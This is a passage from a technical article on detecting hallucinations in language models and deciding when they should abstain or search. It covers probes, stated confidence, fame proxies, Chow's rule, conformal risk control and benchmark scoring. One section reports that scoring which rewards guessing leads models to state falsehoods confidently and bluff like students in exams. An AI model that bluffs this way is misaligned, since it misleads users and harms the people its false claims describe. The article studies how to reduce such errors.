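The probe didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was hard to calibrate. It also needs labelled answers, ideally to the kind of questions users will ask. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when trained on questions from a different set, so a probe trained on trivia may do poorly on local politics. Larger models may also fail differently from the small ones tested.

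### Confidence stated in words

The easiest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence may not be calibrated.

A variant shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main one is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "True". In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, even with some solved examples in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size, and the models tested were from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

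Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked four models for their confidence during tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. Stated confidence may still work for a question about a birthday, which is much simpler, but an operator should check it against a few hundred questions with known answers before relying on it.

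### Probes and known-entity features

Other probes detect signs that the model recognises the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's small Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones.

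The researchers then changed the features to see whether doing so affected the answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a similar result with the newer Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activations in the unfamiliar direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing them in the familiar direction cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

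Recognising a name is much easier for a model than knowing facts about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models who various people were, using famous, obscure and invented names. A probe that read the activations before the model wrote anything separated famous from invented names almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.99), even in the smallest model. But from smallest to largest, the models correctly described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes in all five attempts. The grading was strict and sometimes penalised answers cut off by a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

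The models also made almost no use of this information. Two thirds of the athletes' names were obscure or invented, yet the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses. A router that reads the activations could decline or search when the model would make something up.

Such a probe can't catch every error, because it detects whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The city is strongly associated with Obama, so the wrong answer comes from much the same internal process as a right one. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. For Llama 3 8B, detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93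 on errors that depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended on it strongly. A model trained to decline had the same weakness, learning to refuse 82% of the first kind of error and 33% of the second.

Probes take little compute because they need only a single pass through the model, and they can run before or while it writes an answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token, which suits long texts such as biographies and speeches. Labelling the training examples by web search was expensive, but labels for one model's text also worked for training probes on other models.

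### Fame

A router can also estimate what a model knows without examining the model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al.) popularized this idea with its question set, PopQA. The paper used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often it appears in training text, and found that models did much better on popular subjects. Page views are easy to look up, provided the system knows which subject the user means.

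*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into statements of one fact each and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of them overall. Support ranged from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Statements late in a biography were also less accurate than early ones, perhaps because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear in more sources than later details such as awards. Perplexity, which could search the web, did better overall at 71.5%, but its accuracy also fell by half from the most mentioned people to the least.

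ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, but a gap between famous and obscure subjects remains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages. It first checked which facts a model had stored, then whether the model could answer questions about them without extended reasoning. Brzezinka sorted Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten bands by page views and had another model grade one-sentence descriptions of them. Cheang and colleagues had models complete sentences about subjects in three bands.

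| Study | Model | What was counted | Least known | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | ChatGPT (2023) | Supported statements in biographies | 16% | 80% |
| Cheang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Correct sentence completions | 5% | 52% |
| Brzezinka | Bielik 11B | Correct one-sentence descriptions | 6% | 68% |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Stored facts recalled | 63% | 85% |

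The rows cover different tasks and bands, so they can't be used to measure how much better one model is than another. Models can be compared within the Polish test, where Qwen3-14B got only 16% right even in the best-known band. A model trained mainly on other languages can have little information about a person who is famous in Poland. An operator therefore has to work out how accuracy varies with page views separately for each model, and probably for each country.

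On obscure subjects, a stronger model may make more claims that nobody can check. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, moving step by step from well-known subjects to more remote ones. In a sample, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% at the first step to 56% at the sixth. Confirmed errors stayed below 2%, while the share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% to 43%. The low rate of confirmed errors is encouraging for an encyclopedia, but an unverifiable claim that a mayor once took a bribe is still a serious problem.

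A person's fame also doesn't show which facts about them a model knows. A model may know a prominent mayor's party and birthday but not the mayor's role in a planning dispute. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how often the subject and the right answer appear together than on the popularity of either. When models were wrong, they sometimes named someone better known, such as a more famous director than the one who made the film. But a famous name in an answer isn't generally a sign of error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions about scientists with a right and a wrong candidate, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One OpenAI model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%, possibly because it knew enough about the famous scientist to rule them out.

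News can make page views misleading. When a small-town mayor becomes the subject of a scandal, thousands of people look the mayor up, but the model's training may have ended months earlier. A router that relies on current page views would then overestimate what the model knows about the mayor. It should use page views from before the end of training and treat recent events separately.

### Knowledge that a question fails to bring out

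A model can give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned, so wrong answers are a less reliable sign of missing knowledge than we have assumed so far. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Given "The capital of X is", the model produced the exact capital 99.5% of the time. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", it never did. Rewriting the list request to end in "is" raised the exact-answer rate to 94.8%, so the model had already learned the facts.

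The failure came from the model's internal state just before the answer. Replacing that state with the one produced by the familiar wording raised the rate on the list request to 0.963 without further training. A second model, trained earlier on unrelated capitals in five different forms, reached 0.977 on the list request after the same training on the new facts.

Large commercial models are trained on far more varied text, and Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rephrasing in 104 statistical tests on 13 models. But these models often can't recall facts they have stored. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact with the passage in view. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts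 by this measure. They still failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering ordinary questions immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the order was reversed. For example, a model might know that a certain mayor opened a bridge in 1987, yet fail when asked who opened the bridge. The router should therefore measure confidence on the user's actual question, since a good score on a related question may not apply to it.

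A low score can mean that the model needs more time to reason. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. For a creative request with little at stake, letting the model reason may be enough. If an error would hurt someone, a search is usually safer, because a failed answer doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact.

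### Why people are difficult

Models answer questions about people even though most people are obscure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. Without web access, o4-mini got 35.6% right and 36.1% wrong, so about half the answers it gave were false. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 29.8% right and 49.1% wrong. The results don't suggest that these models recognised gaps in their knowledge, though both are older and fairly small.

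Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models often group rarely mentioned individuals together, which limits their ability to reproduce unique details. A test based on agreement could therefore give the wrong result. If asked five times what a small-town mayor did before entering politics, a model might say "lawyer" every time because many politicians were lawyers. It might also answer "no" every time when asked whether the mayor ever faced a fraud charge. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases, although the model had no information about this mayor.

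An operator could test for such behaviour using invented people. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones. If a router lets through a detailed biography of a mayor who doesn't exist, it will probably do the same for an obscure real one. With invented names, the operator also doesn't need to collect private facts about real people.

Namesakes cause a different kind of error, in which each statement is true of someone but the statements aren't all true of the same person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects each. They gave models retrieved passages about a name and asked for a biography. One model's biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth date with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Human annotators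 found that Wikipedia supported 94.8% of the statements from Llama 2 13B when each could match any namesake. When all the statements in a biography had to fit the same person, the figure fell to 78.4%. For ChatGPT, it fell from 98.3% to 92.1%.

These models mixed up people in retrieved text, so the numbers don't measure how often a model merges namesakes in its own memory. This seems likely to happen there too, since training text about both people uses the same name. The signals described above would offer little protection, because a known-entity feature may respond to the famous namesake, the page views may belong to the wrong person, and repeated answers may agree on the same mixture. The router should first establish which person the user means, from the office and town or by asking, and then estimate what the model knows about that person.

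Confidence estimates are least reliable when the model has learned a false claim from its training text, or a strong association that points to the wrong conclusion. News reports that name a whistleblower beside a bribery case could lead a model to call the whistleblower guilty, which may be why ChatGPT accused Brian Hood. The model could repeat such an accusation in every sample, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence, about a person whose name it recognises. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not meant to detect such consistent errors. Even very high confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip the search when an answer accuses a real person.

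## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A router can use a confidence score only after someone sets the minimum score at which the system answers. The right threshold depends on how much worse an error would be than not answering, so two requests that the model is equally likely to get right can need different thresholds. An operator who can't quantify the harm of an error can instead set a maximum error rate and use test questions to find a threshold that meets it.

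### Chow's rule

In its simplest form, the rule that Chow derived for pattern recognition uses three quantities: the probability *p* that the answer is right, the error cost *L*, and the cost *a* of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it abstains, the cost is *a*. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* < *a*, which rearranges to

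*p* > 1 − *a*/*L*

Only the ratio of *L* to *a* matters, so we can set *a* to 1 and express *L* as a multiple of it. The error penalties in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured them for requests about mayors.

| Request | Error cost *L* | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A limerick about an invented mayor | 0.1 | Always answer |
| A real mayor's date of birth, for a pub quiz | 2 | 0.5 |
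| The same date, for an official form | 10 | 0.9 |
| Whether the mayor ever faced a fraud charge | 100 | 0.99 |

This is how the need for factual accuracy affects the decision. A model that is 95% sure should give the date in both cases but shouldn't answer the fraud question. For the limerick, an error is less harmful than an abstention, so the formula gives a negative threshold and the system should always write it.

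The fraud question needs two thresholds, because a false "yes" does more harm than a false "no". Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a false accusation, 100 for a false denial and 1 for abstaining. The system should then answer "yes" only when that answer is more than 99.9% likely to be right, and "no" only when that answer is more than 99% likely to be right. If 2% of comparable mayors have faced a fraud charge and the model has no other information about this one, "no" is 98% likely to be right, but its expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The system should abstain, because the penalty for abstaining is only 1.

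High thresholds also require very accurate probabilities. If a model's confidence is 99% but it is right only 97% of the time, its answers to the fraud question have an expected cost of 3 instead of 1. Real confidence scores are often much less accurate than that. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on one task to 80% on another.

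### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

A risk–coverage curve shows, for each possible threshold, the coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). To draw one, an operator runs the model on questions with known answers and sorts its answers from most to least confident. The operator then counts the answers in that order, recording the coverage and selective risk after adding each one.

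The model in the earlier example gave 200 dates of birth, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and got 150 right. Its curve shows a risk of 10% at half coverage and 25% at full coverage. If its scores were random, the curve would be roughly flat at 25%, because declining questions at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest. With perfect scores, the risk would stay at zero up to 75% coverage, then rise to 25% at full coverage. The area under the curve summarises how well a score works, and a smaller area is better.

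A fair test of how well two models decide when to abstain compares their error rates at the same coverage. Without the curve, it is easy to mistake a model that rarely answers for one that is good at choosing which questions to answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives a right answer to only about 5%, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

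A limit on selective risk is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the average, so easy questions can make up for doubtful ones. This is bad for the people whom the doubtful answers describe. Suppose a system answers 90 questions with 99% confidence and 20 more with 50% confidence, and the scores are calibrated. It will make about 11 errors in 110 answers, which just meets a 10% limit, although half of the last 20 answers are wrong. Chow's rule with an error cost of 10 would have declined those 20.

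### Choosing a threshold from held-out questions

The simplest method is to choose the lowest threshold at which the error rate on some test questions stays below the target. But the test questions may happen to be easy, and trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that correct for this without requiring calibrated scores or any assumption about how the model works.

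Kotte's version starts with held-out questions, which played no part in training the model or designing the score. It goes through a fixed grid of 200 thresholds, strictest first. At each threshold that lets through at least 20 answers, it computes the error rate among them and adds a margin for chance. It continues while the total is within the target, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The simplest margin is

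√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

where *n* is the number of answers let through and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 10% and 600 answers, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 5% is enough to certify a target of 10%.

Strict targets need far more data. To certify a 1% error rate with this margin, an operator would need about 15,000 answers with no errors. Another margin that Kotte tested, which accounts for how much the errors vary, reduces this to about 700, again with no errors. Someone would still have to verify the answer to each question, and 700 is a lot of questions on a topic such as whether particular mayors faced criminal charges.

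The original form of conformal risk control doesn't directly cover the error rate among answered questions. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that its standard guarantee requires a loss that can only fall, or only rise, as the threshold increases. But a stricter threshold may raise the error rate by removing a right answer and leaving the wrong ones. Kotte avoids the problem by testing the thresholds in a fixed order.

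Lin and Dong instead score each question so that the scores add up to zero or less exactly when the system meets its target error rate. With a target of 10%, a right answer scores −0.1, a wrong answer 0.9 and an abstention 0, so nine right answers offset one wrong one. Their method picks the lowest threshold for which the average score plus a small correction is at most zero, both at that threshold and at every stricter one. With a target of 15%, the error rate averaged 14.3% on a set of conversational questions, of which the system answered 46.2%, and 13.8% on a set of medical questions, of which it answered 58.7%. The system answered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the questions than a method using the simple margin above, but the guarantee holds only in the limit as the held-out set grows.

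### What the guarantee covers

Under Kotte's guarantee, the error rate among future answers stays within the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee assumes that the held-out questions and future requests are independent draws from the same source, and it applies only to the average over all answered requests. Suppose a system answers 900 questions about national politicians with a 5% error rate and 100 about small-town mayors with a 50% error rate. It makes 95 errors in 1,000 answers, which meets a 10% target, but its answers about small-town mayors are too unreliable to use.

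The operator can choose a separate threshold for each group if each one has enough labelled questions. This works for broad groups such as local politicians, but it can't give a guarantee for each person, because there are too few labelled questions about any one mayor. An error rate of 10% across the group could still mean that most of the errors are about one mayor.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, offers a guarantee about the error rate on a single question. The system samples answers to the question and checks each one until it can show that the error rate is above or below the limit, or until it runs out of samples. It answers only if it has shown that the rate is below the limit. By Mohandas's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes nearly 300 samples, even if none of them contains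 an error. The method also needs a checker that can recognise a false answer. For a fraud charge, the checker would probably have to consult court records, and it would then be simpler to answer from those records.

Future requests often don't resemble the held-out ones. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to others on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't fix this at any of seven adjustment speeds, although it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. Requests can also change suddenly, for example when an election or a scandal changes what people ask about a mayor. Such adjustments also depend on someone reporting the errors, and a person whom a chatbot has falsely accused may never hear about it.

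### How much a system must decline

Before choosing a threshold, an operator can work out whether the target is realistic. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α the target and *M* the largest possible loss on one question. If μ is above α, the system must abstain on at least this share of requests:

(μ − α) / (*M* − α)

The proof splits the average loss μ between answered and declined requests. If the system answers a share *c* of the requests and meets its target, those requests contribute at most α*c* to μ. The declined requests would have contributed at most *M*(1 − *c*). Therefore μ ≤ α*c* + *M*(1 − *c*), and solving for 1 − *c* gives the bound.

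When every answer is either right or wrong, μ is the base error rate and *M* is 1. In Kotte's example, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% on extracting names from news text. With a target error rate of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%. Out of 100 requests, a system with a perfect score would decline 15.6 that the model would have got wrong. That leaves 8.4 errors among 84.4 answers, which is 10%. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42%, the minimum rises to 35.6%. For a set of open-ended questions that smaller models got wrong 80% of the time, it was 78%.

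A smaller *M* makes the minimum larger, because each abstention removes less of the total loss. With the same μ and α, an *M* of 0.5 raises the minimum from 15.6% to 35%. *M* can be this small when the loss measures partial errors, such as the share of wrong fields in a form, and no answer is completely wrong.

Like the conformal guarantee, the bound describes an average over one population of requests, so the base error rate must be measured on requests like those the system will receive. The bound also assumes that the system can only answer or abstain. If the system can also search, and searching makes its answers more accurate, μ falls and so does the minimum abstention rate. A real system has to abstain more often than this minimum because no score identifies errors perfectly. If the score contains no information about which answers are wrong, the only way to guarantee the target is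 to decline every request.

### Training a model to abstain

The methods so far filter the model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to say when it doesn't know. R-Tuning, an early method, labels the questions a model gets wrong with "I don't know" and trains the model on them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, these rewards correspond to *a* = 1 and *L* = 2, so a model that maximised its reward would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure.

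Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a threshold on the original model's confidence, at the same coverage. TruthRL made fewer errors, mostly because of which questions it declined. The original model would have got 84.3% of them wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy did just as well, at 84.6%, but a threshold on token probabilities reached only 59.5%. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, because its training corrected more answers than it spoiled.

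TAPS first trains the model only to answer correctly, then decides when to abstain by applying a threshold to a confidence estimate. When that estimate came from a probe of the model's activations and the methods answered the same share of questions, TAPS's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 points below R-Tuning's. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and TAPS did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The tests also covered only three open models on short factual questions. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so operators who use TAPS need to refit the probe after training.

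TAPS's bigger advantage for a router is that an operator can set a different threshold for each request without changing the model, such as 0.5 for a pub-quiz question and 0.99 for an accusation. TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. They also cite work in which it was difficult to prompt a trained model to answer more or less often. Abstention training still makes sense for a chatbot whose users can't see a confidence score, but it is poorly suited to cases where the seriousness of an error varies from one request to the next.

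### Whether grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In Chow's terms, an error is then no worse than an abstention, so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, but students later learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is valuable.

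Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 4 of them right. On a test that counts only right answers, model B scores 64 to model A's 60, although it made 36 false statements and model A made none. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests of hallucination won't change much while most of the influential tests reward guessing. They want the designers of those tests to change the scoring and state how confident a model must be before it answers. To make a threshold of *t* optimal, a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, which is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 99 points for 0.99.

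The argument about incentives is valid, but new scoring may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds that human raters are another cause, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers. Developers use such ratings to train models, so models would still be rewarded for sounding sure even if every public test changed.

Some wrong answers are also learned falsehoods rather than guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. If a model has learned a false accusation as firmly as a true fact, no scoring system gives it a reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that later training has reduced common misconceptions. But a false claim about one small-town mayor is much harder to train away, because the developers may never have heard of it.

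TruthRL raises a third doubt, because its coverage hardly changed when its reward did. That result comes from small models and one training method, so it doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, but it suggests that developers can't count on a model to adopt whatever threshold the scoring implies.

At least one prominent ranking has changed its scoring to reward models for avoiding wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index of model ability now gives a 5% weight to avoiding wrong answers on its AA-Omniscience test and a 10% weight to right answers.

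### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests models, without web access, on short factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, in which each model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, which implies an error cost of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, like TruthRL's reward. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

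Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, but Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67.

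That model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 models usually abstain on the questions they don't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon with high reasoning gets 58% right with a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon gets 48% right with a rate of 4%. With medium reasoning, Carbon's rate is also 4%.

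Chow's costs can show which model is better for a given use. The table gives the total cost per 100 questions, where each abstention costs 1 and partly right answers count as abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Cost if *L* = 2 | Cost if *L* = 10 | Cost if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 33 | 129 | 1,209 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 47 | 83 | 488 |
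| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 54 | 70 | 250 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the best choice when the penalty for errors is low, but Argon is better once an error is penalised about four times as heavily as an abstention. At an error penalty of 100, an operator would do better to decline every question than to pass on answers from any of these models. The questions are difficult and aren't mainly about people, so the numbers don't transfer directly to questions about mayors. But they do show that models left to choose when to answer don't abstain often enough for serious accusations, even when their instructions favour abstaining.

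Models with similar net scores can differ widely in how many wrong answers they give. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Out of 100 questions, that is about 8 wrong answers for Argon and 19 for Astra.

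The hallucination rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 currently declines 9 of every 100 questions. If it answered one of those correctly, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), although it made no new errors. With the weights in Artificial Analysis' main index, the higher rate would lower the model's score by slightly more than the extra right answer raised it. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the share of right answers.

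The model that knows the most is not necessarily the best at abstaining, because recalling a fact and judging whether one has recalled it correctly are different abilities, which developers can train separately. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the original test on accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Argon's accuracy on that test was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a later model in the same line, but its hallucination rate was far lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Argon may have lost some accuracy by declining questions it would have got right.

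A more knowledgeable model may also find it harder to recognise which questions it can't answer, as in OpenAI's example of the model that knows some Māori. Comparing hallucination rates would then be a little unfair to the more knowledgeable model, because it is judged on a different set of questions.

Argon would not necessarily make fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2 if both answered the same number of questions, because each result is a single point on a risk–coverage curve. Claude Fable 5.2 answers up to 91% of the questions, and if its confidence scores are good, a stricter threshold could leave it with very few errors at Argon's coverage of about 50%. An operator with access to such scores should compare the models at the same coverage. Without them, a model that already declines reliably may be the better first stage of a router. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models with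 less knowledge but a low hallucination rate, because an abstention by such a model is a useful signal that the question should go to an external tool.

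## Deciding when to search and whether the evidence is enough

A search can replace a doubtful memory with a document, but it takes time and money and sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. A router should search when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of searching. Let *e*₀ be the chance of an error without a search, *e*₁ the chance with one, *L* the error cost and *c* the cost of the search. The router should then search when

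(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *L* > *c*

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) states a similar rule that compares the expected gain in answer quality with a penalty for retrieval. Suppose that abstaining has a penalty of 1, as in the examples of Chow's rule, and that a search has a penalty of 0.05 and lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 3%. For a pub-quiz question with an error penalty of 2, the search prevents 0.04 of expected harm, slightly less than its own penalty. For the question about the mayor's fraud charge, with an error penalty of 100, it prevents 2, which is forty times its own penalty. The router should answer the quiz question from memory and look up the fraud charge, even though the model's confidence is the same for both answers.

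Published methods mostly leave out *L* and try to predict only whether a search would improve the answer. Even with an accurate prediction, the system must still judge whether the documents it finds are good enough to use.

### Designs from 2023 and 2024

Three designs from these years still influence how systems search, although the models they used are long out of date. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE for long texts, where the need for a particular fact often becomes clear only during writing. The model drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the system runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. In a speech for a mayor's retirement, for example, a low probability on the year the mayor took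 office would trigger a search for that sentence alone.

Using the draft itself as the search query can repeat the mistake. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, but he actually attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the incorrect sentence may find pages that seem to confirm it. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query or turns them into a question about which university Biden attended. The same precaution is sensible for accusations, since a search for "mayor convicted of fraud" favours pages that mention the mayor and fraud together.

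FLARE matched or beat the other retrieval methods on four tasks with a version of GPT-3.5. But it needs access to token probabilities, and it doesn't search when the model assigns high probabilities to the words of a false statement.

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to signal when it needs a search. Before each sentence, the model writes a special symbol, added to its vocabulary, that means "search", "don't search" or "carry on with the current evidence". After a search, it drafts a version of the sentence for each passage. It then rates whether the passage is relevant, how well it supports the sentence (fully, partly or not at all) and how useful the response is. The system picks a version by adding a weighted sum of these ratings to the sentence's probability.

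To create the training data, GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of symbol. A smaller model learned to imitate those labels and inserted symbols into a large set of texts. The main model then learned to predict the symbols along with the ordinary words.

An operator can also make the system search whenever the probability of the "search" symbol exceeds a chosen threshold. Asai and colleagues recommend searching often for factual tasks and less often for tasks such as writing an essay about a personal experience. A router could use a lower threshold when a request names a real person. The ratings of how well a passage supports a sentence are less reassuring, because the model that wrote the sentence also produces them, and a mistaken passage can fully support a false sentence.

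*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) puts a small classifier in front of the model. It sorts questions into those the model can answer from memory, those that need one search and those that need several searches in sequence. No labelled examples existed, so the researchers tried all three approaches on each training question and labelled it with the simplest one that gave the right answer. If all three failed, the label depended on whether the question came from a set of one-step or multi-step questions.

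This labelling method gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that answered "no" to every question about fraud charges would usually be right, so the classifier would learn that such questions don't need a search. An operator could reduce this problem by including many training questions about mayors who did face charges. The classifier also measures how complicated a question is, and a question about a fraud charge is simple.

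### Simple signals against complex pipelines

Many researchers built more elaborate versions of these designs. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), also known as AdaRAGUE, tested whether the added complexity was worthwhile. It compared eight such pipelines with 27 standard uncertainty measures, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six sets. The table gives results for three of the sets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly need one fact per question, while 2WikiMultiHopQA needs several. "Maximum entropy", one of the simple measures, is the model's uncertainty at the least certain token of its answer.

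| Method | Natural Questions: right (searches per question) | TriviaQA: right (searches) | 2WikiMultiHopQA: right (searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 42.4% (2.85) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% (0.98) | 62.8% (0.54) | 45.4% (2.64) |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6% (0.73) | 65.0% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.95) |

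On TriviaQA, searching for every question made the model less accurate than never searching. Using maximum entropy to decide when to search worked better than either policy, and it searched for only about one question in five. On the two sets of one-step questions, it also did better than FLARE and Adaptive-RAG with fewer searches. Some pipelines required a lot of computation. One version of Rowen ran the language model 55 times per question on Natural Questions and got 49.4% right.

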